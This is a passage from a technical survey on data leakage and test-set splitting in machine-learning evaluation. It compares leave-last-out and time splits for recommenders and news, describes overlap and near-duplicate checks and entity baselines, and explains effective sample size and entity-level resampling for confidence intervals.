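Leave-last-out is popular because every user supplies a test row and the task resembles what a live system does. Its weakness is that users stop at different times, so the test rows are spread over most of the dataset's history. In the eight datasets Gusak and colleagues studied, the test period covered 67% to 100% of the timeline. A time split that put the last 10% of interactions in the test set usually reduced this to less than 15%, but left only 10% to 44% of users to test on.

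A time split also requires a decision about which clicks to predict, since a user may have thirty after the cut-off date. Gusak and colleagues used as their reference a test that predicts each of these clicks in turn, with all earlier clicks as input, including those after the cut-off. This is close to how a live system works between two rounds of training, but it takes a lot of computing. They trained three sequential models with more than 100 settings each and checked whether tests that need less computing ranked the settings in the same order.

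They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the average τ for NDCG@10 across the datasets.

| Test | Kendall's τ with the reference |
|---|---|
| Time split, one random click per user | 0.91 |
| Time split, each user's last click | 0.83 |
| Leave-last-out | 0.71 |
| Time split, each user's first click after the date | 0.62 |
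| Time split, all later clicks as one set | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.71 means leave-last-out and the reference agree on roughly 85% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably unrelated to leakage, because the time-split tests can score the same trained models on some of the same clicks, while leave-last-out needs models trained on different data.

Two versions of the time split did worse than leave-last-out, so splitting at a common date is not enough by itself. One version tests on each user's first click after the date, which is unusual because it tends to start a new visit. On MovieLens-20M, the median gap between this click and the one before it was about 245 days, compared with 14 seconds for clicks in the reference test. The other version tests on all later clicks as one set, which is a different task because the model has to predict what a user will do over weeks or years without seeing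 any of it.

When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, leave-last-out closely matched the reference. It may well identify the right type of model, then, but it is a less reliable guide to the settings. The choice of target made more difference. On MovieLens-1M, their version of SASRec came first of four models in the reference test and last when it had to predict all later clicks at once. The main conclusion of *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) also held up under a different split. Its simple method was competitive with trained models under leave-last-out and still had the best results on five of six datasets under a time split.

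The scores themselves can change a great deal. Volodkevich and colleagues trained SASRec on six datasets under both splits and measured NDCG@10 for each user's last item.

| Dataset | Leave-last-out | Time split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.0566 | 0.0348 | −39% |
| Diginetica (online shopping) | 0.1663 | 0.1443 | −13% |
| Dressipi (fashion) | 0.1318 | 0.1343 | +2% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1861 | 0.0905 | −51% |
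| MovieLens-20M | 0.1601 | 0.0836 | −48% |
| Zvuk (music streaming) | 0.2594 | 0.1529 | −41% |

As with LaMP's two divisions, these changes do not measure the effect of leakage, because the test rows and training sets differ. The share of leaking rows does not measure it either. SplitLight flags 89% of Diginetica's leave-last-out test items as affected by leakage, yet the score differs by only 13%. Diginetica covers five months, which may leave less time for habits and products to change. The study trained a single model, so it gives no evidence about model rankings.

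### What makes the leave-last-out test easier

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, examined why a model would benefit from overlapping training and test periods. They measured the share of steps from one item to the next in the test data that also occurred in the training data. In two online-shopping datasets, this share was clearly higher with leave-last-out than with a time split, even though the test sets were the same size, so leave-last-out is easier for a model that memorises such steps. In a third dataset, which covers only 18 days, the shares were similar. The comparison supports repeated steps as an explanation but does not measure how much the overlap raises accuracy.

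Leakage through time is one of four flaws they describe. The others can distort a comparison whatever the split:

- Researchers use data that doesn't suit the task, such as film ratings to study the order in which people watch films.
- They filter the data heavily, for example by keeping only very active users, and then make claims about everybody.
- They rank the right item against a small random sample of others instead of the whole catalogue.

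The last flaw can make a poor model look excellent. An item that the model ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it is ranked against only 100 randomly sampled items. Hidasi and Czapp report on their poster for the paper that about half of the papers they examined had at least one of the four flaws and about a quarter had all four.

Tied timestamps are a particular problem for leave-last-out, which depends on knowing which of a user's interactions came last. Volodkevich and colleagues found that 53% of interactions in MovieLens-1M share a timestamp with another interaction by the same user. Hidasi and Czapp found that the MovieLens-10M file lists interactions by user and item number, so tied ratings end up in item-number order. Two people who rated the same films in different orders can then appear to have rated them in the same order, and a model can learn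 this artificial pattern. When Volodkevich and colleagues shuffled the tied rows, leave-last-out scores fell by up to 9.5%, but they saw no such effect with a time split.

### New users and old models after a time split

A time split can unintentionally become a test on new users. Half of MovieLens users submit all their ratings within about an hour and don't come back, so few users are active both before and after any given date. When Volodkevich and colleagues held out the last 10% of interactions, 82.6% of the test users in MovieLens-20M were new, as were all of those in Diginetica and Dressipi. A model that needs a trained vector for each user would fail on these tests, while one that uses the user's recent clicks may do well. Comparing the two would mostly measure how they handle new users.

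The cut-off date can also make the test period unrealistically long. MovieLens-1M received most of its ratings early, so the last 10% span more than two years, or 76% of the dataset's timeline. No company would leave a recommender without retraining for that long. A shorter test period solves this but leaves fewer test rows.

To avoid the dilemma, Ji and colleagues propose a "timeline scheme". The program goes through all interactions in time order, updating the model and generating a recommendation at each test row. The model has learned only from earlier interactions at that point, and test rows can come from any period. However, the model must be able to learn in small steps, which many published models can't do. *RecNextEval* (2026) offers a simpler version that releases the data in blocks. For example, a model trains on January and February and then predicts March. Someone who first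 appears in March is a new user in that test and may be a known one in April.

Validation raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Gusak and colleagues compared three ways of choosing settings for a time-split test: a second, earlier cutoff date, each user's last training item, and the full histories of 1,024 held-out users. All three agreed with the reference test to a similar degree, with a τ of up to 0.83 for the date, 0.82 for the last items and 0.80 for the held-out users. Using an earlier date keeps the most recent rows out of training. On Amazon beauty products, retraining the chosen model with those rows included raised its score from 0.022 to 0.040. Researchers who skip this retraining may underrate their model by more than most published improvements.

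Even with a clean time split, the best-scoring model may not be the one people would like most. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked 97 model configurations on MovieLens with a time split. They compared the result with a ranking based on 51 users who said how much they wanted to see many films. The highest τ for any design was 0.43, or agreement on about 72% of pairs. Under that design, the model that did best with the 51 users came 40th. People rate only films they have found and watched, so a test based on ratings can't give a model credit for a good suggestion they never came across.

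### News recommendation

The problem of time is worse for news, because most articles lose their readers within days. MIND, the best-known public dataset of news recommendations, contains six weeks of clicks from Microsoft News in 2019. Its official split is by date, with the sixth week used for testing, the fifth for training and validation, and the earlier weeks for each reader's history. The same readers can appear in both the training and test sets, but many of the articles in the test week are new.

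Some researchers have split MIND differently, so their scores are not comparable with those from the official split. If a random split puts clicks from the same afternoon in both the training and test sets, a model can learn which articles were popular that afternoon. In the official test set, many articles have no clicks in the training data, so the model must rank them from their text.

A model that learns one vector per article struggles with new articles just as other models struggle with new users. Volodkevich and colleagues, who worked with shopping and film data, normally removed new items from their time-split tests. When they kept new items in, SASRec's score fell by 20% on Amazon beauty products, where 22% of the items to predict were new, and by 28% on Dressipi, where 33% were. (They give the largest fall as 20% in their text, but their table shows 28% for Dressipi.) These falls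 are roughly what one would expect if the model missed every new item. In the unfiltered Diginetica data, the share of clicks on new items rose from nearly 20% to 40% during the test period, so a model that can't handle new items gets steadily worse until someone retrains it.

Whether training and test sets should have disjoint article IDs depends on when the system chooses articles. A site that retrains its model every hour will have clicks on most of the articles it recommends, and using those clicks is legitimate if they precede the test click. Removing these articles from the test would make it harder than real use. A site that has to choose its front page at six in the morning has no clicks on the new articles. To test this case, the training clicks must not include any article to be predicted. The reader's history can still contain old articles, because the system would have that data.

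Randomly splitting articles so that none appears in both sets is not enough for the morning test. If the training set has Tuesday's articles about a resignation and the test set has Monday's first report of it, the model is trained on later evidence that the story attracts readers. It is safer to split by date first and then score only the articles that first appeared after that date. If the model chooses from a list that mixes old and new articles, it may favor those with clicks in the training data, so separate scores for old and new articles are more informative than a single total.

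News can also be split by subject. Sun mentions a news-recommendation paper that did this but excludes it from the count of 88. This kind of split tests whether a model can recommend articles on topics absent from its training data, which is harder and less common than recommending a new article on a familiar topic.

### Choosing a split by use

| What the model will do | How to split | What it may know about a test user |
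|---|---|---|
| Recommend items to current users over the next week | One date for everyone | All clicks before the one to predict |
| Recommend items to new users after a few clicks | One date, with the test users also held out of training | Their first few clicks |
| Recommend items to first-time visitors | One date, with the test users also held out of training | No clicks, only facts such as the language or time of day |
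| Rank articles that nobody has read yet | One date, scoring only articles that appeared after it | Earlier clicks, including those on old articles |
| Fill in missing ratings in a fixed collection, with no claim about the future | At random within each user's ratings | The user's other ratings, whatever their date |

The random split in the last row is valid because the claim doesn't involve time. Mancino and colleagues also consider random splits appropriate for reconstructing missing entries in a static table.

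*HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting user behaviour, combines a fixed date with held-out users, as in the second row. This wastes less data than holding out both users and articles. Suppose researchers hold out 20% of the users and the last 10% of the period, and activity is even across users and time. The known users' earlier rows, 72% of the total, are available for training. The new users' earlier rows, another 18%, serve as input at test time, and their later rows, 2%, test the model on new users. The remaining 8% are later rows from known users. Scoring these separately shows how much worse the model does for people it did not train on, over the same weeks and with the same articles.

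## Checking a split and measuring what leaked

A split by user can fail without an error message, for example if the code groups by the wrong column or two accounts turn out to belong to one person. The checks below start with the quickest. Counting shared identifiers takes minutes, while retraining a model under two splits can take days.

### Count what the two sides share

Checking a split means counting, for every column that identifies something, the distinct values that appear in both the training set and the test set. It also means counting the test rows that have those values, because a handful of shared users may have written most of the test messages. The validation set needs the same check.

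No value of the group identifier should appear in both the training and test sets. Other identifiers may overlap, but the overlap limits what the test score can support. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) splits 32,593 course enrolments and finds none in both sets. But all 7 modules and all 22 combinations of module and teaching period appear in both, so the benchmark supports claims only about new enrolments on courses that are also in the training set. A student can enrol more than once, so overlapping student IDs need to be counted separately.

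Comparing identifiers finds only the overlap that somebody recorded, so the next step is to search for near-duplicates. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) checked several collections of baby sounds in which no group was in both the training and test sets and no test file was an exact copy of a training file. Comparing the sound itself still found 42 matching pairs in one collection, including 13 in which the same recording had been saved as two different files.

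The measured overlap may depend on what counts as a match, so it helps to try several definitions. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* tried ten, from identical bytes to the same words in any order, on 1.26 million purchases by the states of California and Washington. Under a row-level split, about 61% of test rows in each collection had a description that also occurred in training. Across the ten definitions, the share stayed between 54.7% and 61.9% in California and between 60.6% and 61.6% in Washington.

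Duplicates don't always inflate a result. *The Long Tail, Not the Front Page* (2026), a study of which sentences readers highlight, found that 5% of test documents had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing them raised the measured advantage of the study's method from 0.045 to 0.047.

### Predict the label from the entity alone

A simple baseline shows how much a model could gain by recognising entities:

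1. For each entity, find the most common label among its training rows.
2. Predict that label for all of the entity's test rows.
3. If an entity has no training rows, predict the most common label in the whole training set.

Suppose 60% of the test messages are harmless, and a baseline that predicts labels from the author alone is right about 85% of them under a row-level split. A text classifier with 87% accuracy has then shown little ability beyond what the author's identity provides. Under a group-wise split, no test entity has training rows, so the baseline should score exactly the same as always predicting the most common label. If the scores differ, some entity appears in both the training and test sets.

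The baseline must use only training labels. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes a software package for finding leakage, gives a simulated example with 40 people and three measurements of pure noise per person. With the data correctly split by person, the AUC was 0.54. With the data still correctly split, adding each person's average label as a feature raised the AUC to 0.92, because that average included the test rows' labels.

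A high baseline shows how much a model could gain by recognising the entities, but the model may not be able to recognise them. Retraining it with a random label for each entity, as Zhou and colleagues did with news sites, directly tests whether it can.

### Compare seen and unseen entities

If a test set contains both seen and unseen entities, you can score the two groups separately without retraining. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) did this for programs that flag violations of rules such as data-protection law. In the test set, 68% of cases came from rules that also had cases in training. AUROC (another name for AUC) was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those with unseen rules, so familiar rules did not seem to inflate the overall score.

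The comparison should also cover each class or subject, because a stable total can hide opposite effects, as it did in the dialogue data. In this study, AUROC for fundamental rights, one of 19 subjects, fell from 0.909 to 0.731. This drop could be chance. Only 31 of the subject's 200 test cases had unseen rules, a standard approximation gives the 0.731 a margin of error of about 0.18, and one of the 19 subjects had to rank last.

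The weakness of this check is that it compares two different sets of rows, seen and unseen. In a row-level split, an entity is unseen only if none of its rows are in training, which mostly happens to entities with one or two rows. Their rows may be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage.

### Rerun the model under both splits

The most direct check is to train the same model under a row-level split and a group-wise split, keeping the number of training rows, the settings and the averaging method the same. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) compared two classifiers of leukaemia images in this way. When all of a patient's images were on one side of the split, AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.880 for one classifier and from 0.916 to 0.878 for the other. The row-level split inflated both scores by about the same amount, so it still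 ranked the classifiers correctly.

Leakage can also favour one method over another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that detect hallucinations, or false statements by a language model. On ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, the model chooses between two people based on clues such as their awards and education. A detector then estimates whether the answer is correct.

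Tong and colleagues' detector removes influential phrases from the question and measures how the language model's preference changes. They compared it with a small neural network that takes the language model's internal states as input. The table shows AUROC when all questions about a person are on the same side of the split ("by person") and when questions are split at random. "Known facts" means a separate test had confirmed that the language model knew the relevant facts.

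| Language model and questions | Phrase removal, by person | Phrase removal, random | Internal states, by person | Internal states, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
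| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

For Llama on known facts, the two detectors score almost the same under the random split, 0.917 and 0.904. When the data is split by person, the phrase-removal detector leads by 0.143. In two other rows, Mistral on known facts and Qwen on all questions, the random split ranks the wrong detector first.

Recognising a person could help because a language model may know little about an obscure scientist and get most questions about them wrong. Grouping the Llama questions on known facts by person gives 335 groups of about three questions each, so under a random 80/20 split, almost every test question is about someone who also appears in the training set.

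Internal states can still be useful for new people. In another test split by person, a simpler classifier that used the internal states for both candidate answers, without removing any phrases, reached 0.894, so the neural network's weakness may lie in how it uses the states.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Tong and colleagues report the neural network's score as 0.765 in the table but 0.730 in their text and main results. They also write that they did not complete the comparison for Mistral and Qwen, although the table includes both, so the two reversals need confirmation.

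The paper acknowledges that the two splits were also evaluated differently. Scores for the split by person come from five-fold cross-validation, while scores for the random split come from single test sets. Pooling the predictions of five separately trained models can lower AUROC, because the models' scores may not be on the same scale. But this should affect both detectors, so it is unlikely to explain why one lost 0.139 and the other only 0.009.

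### Why two measures of the same leak differ

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* compared seen with unseen items and also changed the split. The task is to assign each purchase a product code based on its description. The table shows percent accuracy on the California purchases at the most detailed level of the code. The "seen" and "new" descriptions both come from the row-level test.

| Model | Seen | New | Gap | Row-level, all | Group-wise | Drop |
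|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 56.0 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 |
| Nearest class average | 28.7 | 15.7 | 13.0 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.0 | 29.2 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 |
| DistilBERT | 54.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 |

(The study calculated the drops before rounding.)

The gap between seen and new descriptions is 13 to 24 points, while the drops all fall within the 0.8 to 8.6 point range mentioned earlier.

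Part of the difference is arithmetic. If a share s of test rows has a seen description, the row-level accuracy is

sA_seen + (1 − s)A_new,

which exceeds the accuracy on new descriptions by s(A_seen − A_new). For naive Bayes, s is 58.2%, so the excess is 0.582 × 24.1, or 14.0 points.

The drop is still only 5.1 points because the same method scored higher in the group-wise test (40.8%) than on the new descriptions in the row-level test (31.9%), probably because the two sets contain different kinds of items. In a row-level split, a description that occurs once in the data is always new if it lands in the test set, but one with many copies almost always has a copy in training, so the new rows are mostly rare purchases. A group-wise split also holds out common purchases with all their copies, and these may be easier to classify because similar products remain in training.

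*Spend Classification Without Leakage* attributes the difference partly to near-duplicates and brand names that remain in both the training and test sets, and partly to a more varied training set under the group-wise split. The second reason is doubtful, because a group-wise training set contains either most copies of a description or none, so it should have fewer distinct descriptions than an ungrouped one with the same number of rows.

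Which figure is more useful depends on the system. The study's author also runs a commercial classifier, which looks up items the customer has already coded and uses a model only for the rest. Reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions from that model, close to the 31.9% for new descriptions in the benchmark. The match may be partly luck, because acceptance rates differed by about nine percentage points among the three customers. The group-wise figure would be more relevant to a company that starts with no coded purchases from a customer.

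The leak also changed which model looked best. On the Washington purchases, nearest neighbour scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1% under the row-level split, a difference within the margin of error. Under the group-wise split, DistilBERT scored 83.0% and nearest neighbour 79.5%.

### What else can lower the score

A lower score under a group-wise split doesn't prove that the model was recognising entities. Other things change with the split:

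| What may change | How to check or control it |
|---|---|
| Number of training rows | Cut both training sets to the same size |
| Mix of labels in the test | Score a baseline that always predicts the most common label, and recalculate the scores for a common mix |
| Difficulty of the test entities | Repeat the group-wise split many times and report the spread |
| Variety of the training set | Train on fewer and fewer entities with the number of rows fixed, and see how fast the score falls |
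| Repeated text | Remove or group near-duplicates before comparing splits |
| Way of calculating the score | Use the same number of folds and the same averaging |

The label mix can shift noticeably even in large datasets. In the California purchases, always predicting the most common product family was right 4.9% of the time under the row-level split and 7.0% under the group-wise split. This baseline ignores the text, so leakage cannot explain the difference.

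The difficulty of a test set can vary widely with the group held out. When Bayerl and colleagues held out one stuttering podcast at a time, their F1 scores for repeated sounds ranged from 0.19 to 0.70. They warn that researchers could pick whichever split makes their system look best.

A row-level training set has rows from nearly every user, while a group-wise one may have rows from only 80% of them, so the group-wise score may be lower partly because the model trained on fewer users. If cutting the share of users in training from 80% to 60% hardly lowers the score, the missing users probably don't explain the drop between the two splits. If the score falls steeply, they may explain much of it.

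Korkmaz warns that when the predictors and the folds both change, one cannot attribute the difference to leakage alone. Changing the split has a similar problem, because it changes both the training set and the test rows. The cleanest solution is to fix the test rows and train the model on three sets of equal size with the same mix of labels:

1. Rows from other users only.
2. The same rows, with some replaced by other messages from the test users.
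3. The same rows, with an equal number replaced by messages from additional users who are not in the test.

The second score minus the third estimates the benefit of training on data from the test users. The third minus the first estimates the benefit of a more varied training set. Amini and colleagues used a version of the first two sets in their dialogue experiment. The third set is useful when there are few training users.

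### How much evidence the test set contains

A correct split removes the overlap with training, but the test rows can still depend on each other. If a model misreads one user's sarcasm, it may get all twenty of that user's messages wrong. The test then has fewer independent results than rows. For entities of equal size, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of rows, m the number per entity, and ρ the correlation between the results for two rows of the same entity. If ρ is 0, the rows are as informative as independent ones. If ρ is 1, each entity counts as a single result.

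With 1,000 rows, 20 per user and a ρ of 0.3, the effective size is 1,000/6.7, or about 149. An accuracy of 80% then has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points instead of 2.5. The table shows the effective size of 1,000 rows for other values.

| Rows per entity | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 455 | 294 |
| 20 | 513 | 149 | 81 |
| 50 | 290 | 64 | 33 |

Adding rows from the same entities helps only up to a point, because the effective size can never exceed the number of entities divided by ρ. For example, 50 users with a ρ of 0.3 are equivalent to at most 167 independent rows, even if each user writes thousands of messages. ρ is rarely known precisely, which is one reason Baygin and colleagues count people instead of rows.

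If entities differ in size, m should be the average entity size taken over rows, not over entities. In the earlier example with 900 users who wrote one message each and 100 who wrote fifty, the average over users is 5.9 but the average over messages is 42.5. With a ρ of 0.3, the 5,900 messages count as about 440 independent ones. Using the average over users would give about 2,400.

The correlation also depends on what researchers measure. When they compare two models on the same rows, ρ refers to the difference between the models' results, and it may be much smaller because both models tend to do badly on the same people. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated ρ for language models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the third- and fourth-ranked models, ρ was only 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per subject,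 this still increased the variance by 19%.

### Resampling by entity

Researchers can avoid assuming a value for ρ by resampling the test results:

1. Save the label, the prediction and the entity for every test row.
2. Draw entities at random until there are as many as in the test set, allowing repeats.
3. Take all rows of each entity drawn, twice if it came up twice, and calculate the score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

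Two models can be compared by calculating both scores on each resample and taking the difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers resampling by cluster, which also works for macro F1 and AUC, even though they are not simple averages over rows.

*KinyaMed* (2026) has an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built by rearranging the parts of nine sentences. Resampling the sentences estimates how much the score would change with nine different sentences, which is what a user would want to know. Resampling single rows only estimates the change from other rearrangements of the same nine.

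Resampling whole questions can show much more variation in a measure than resampling individual rows. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared the two for a threshold-based measure, using a public dataset with 25,028 rows from 500 questions. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.876 to 0.905 when it drew whole questions, but only from 0.888 to 0.894 when it drew rows. One estimate of the effective sample size was 812 and another was about 1,300, so such estimates are rough.

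For an average score, there is also a direct formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error from

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE₀ is the usual standard error for independent rows, s_i is the score on row i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different rows from the same entity. If an entity's rows tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On real language-model tests, the corrected error was up to three times the usual one.

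Neither method is reliable with very few entities. *WARP* (2026), which selects reviews that reflect the range of customer opinion, resampled its results by entity 10,000 times. For one dataset with four entities, it reports an average improvement of 5.32 with an interval from 0.67 to 10.38, and notes that the interval excludes zero. But four entities allow only 35 different resamples, and if the method happened to help on all four, no resample could have a negative average. With so few entities, showing each one's result separately is more informative.

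### Overlapping windows in the test set

Overlapping windows make test sets look much larger than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) studies this with movement-sensor data split by person. It distinguishes three claims: that one model is better on the recorded data, on new recordings of the same people, or on new people. For new people, it calculates the difference between the models for each person and then averages over people, so that people with long recordings don't count more.

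In a simulation, two models were equally accurate on new people, so any difference a test found between them was a false alarm. With a test at the 5% level, treating every window as independent gave a false alarm 72.4% of the time. Correcting for the dependence between nearby windows in a recording only lowered this to 66.2%, because it ignored the differences between people. Comparing averages per person gave 5.5%, close to the intended 5%.

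They then compared a random forest with MiniROCKET, another classifier, on recordings from 51 people in one dataset and 22 in another. Overlapping consecutive windows by 75% produced almost four times as many test rows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which model was more accurate.

In the dataset with 22 people, the random forest was 0.07 points more accurate than MiniROCKET. The 95% interval for this difference ran from −0.36 to 0.50 points for the recorded data, which suggests that the two models are practically equal. For new people, it ran from −4.55 to 4.69, so either model could be clearly better. In the dataset with 51 people, MiniROCKET led by more than 9 points, and the interval for new people excluded zero even though it was over five times as wide as the interval for the recorded data.

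A valid test can still miss real differences between models. In a simulation where one model was 2 points more accurate, the comparison by person detected the difference only 14.1% of the time. Testing more people solves this, while cutting the same recordings into more windows adds little.

Korkmaz's example shows another way an interval can be too narrow. On gene-activity data, a leaking pipeline had an AUC of 0.791 and a corrected one had an AUC of 0.611, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.186 for the difference. The interval came from 20 repeats of cross-validation on the same data, so it shows that the difference hardly depended on how the data were divided into folds, but gives little indication of how much it would vary with new patients.

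### Entities that a language model already knows

No split can remove what a pretrained language model has already learned about the entities in the test set, such as the news publishers in misinfo-general.

Tong and colleagues tested how such exposure affects answers. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small language models on 40 sentences about each person. At the strongest setting, 28 sentences linked one person in a pair to one institution and two linked that person to a second institution. The counts were reversed for the other person.

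A question then mentioned one of the institutions and asked the models to choose between the two people. The descriptions in the prompt linked both people to that institution, so mentioning it should not have affected the choice, but the models' preference shifted towards the person they had seen with it more often. The table shows the shift in log probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the person's name, averaged over three runs.

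| Model | Equal exposure | Strongest difference in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The effect increased with exposure in all nine runs, so the experiment is good evidence that earlier training text can change a model's answers about an entity even when the prompt gives no reason for the change. But the experiment involved further training of only the last layers of existing models, and it did not measure how much pretraining inflates the score on any benchmark, which probably varies a great deal between tasks.

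Exposure to entities during pretraining can also make a test on new entities easier than expected. Tong and colleagues trained their detector on Llama's answers about scientists and tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.910 for new scientists. They suspect the new subjects were more famous, so Llama had learned more of the relevant facts, but they did not measure how often each name occurred in its pretraining data. They also limited the new questions to those where Llama had learned about both candidates.

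Two tests can reveal part of the problem. One is to give the language model only an entity's name and ask for the label. If it does better than guessing, it has useful prior knowledge. The other is to compare the model's results on older entities with its results on invented ones or ones that appeared after its training data ended. Removing names from the text is weaker protection, because a model may recognise a well-known person from the remaining details.

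### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a split only if they know what the researchers kept apart and how many independent entities the score rests on. A paper should therefore report:

- the claim that the test supports, and the group identifier that follows from it, including how the researchers built it if the data had none;
- a file that gives the set for every row, or the code, seed and data version needed to recreate it;
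- the number of rows and entities in each set, the typical and largest number of rows per entity, and the mix of labels;
- the overlap for every other identifier, and the method, threshold and result of the search for near-duplicates;
- the scores of the majority-label and entity baselines;
- separate scores for seen and unseen entities if the test contains both;
- the spread over several group-wise splits, and a confidence interval based on entities, with the number of entities beside it;
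- for overlapping windows, their length and the distance between their starting points;
- the pretrained models used, the dates their training data ended, and any test of whether they already knew the entities.

Shi and colleagues also ask researchers to choose the metric before they see the results. On their 22-person dataset, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, but MiniROCKET's macro F1 was about 13 points higher, largely because it was better at recognising stair use, a rare activity.

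If privacy allows, researchers should also publish each test row's prediction with an anonymous entity number. Others can then calculate the intervals and check whether a few entities account for most of the result.
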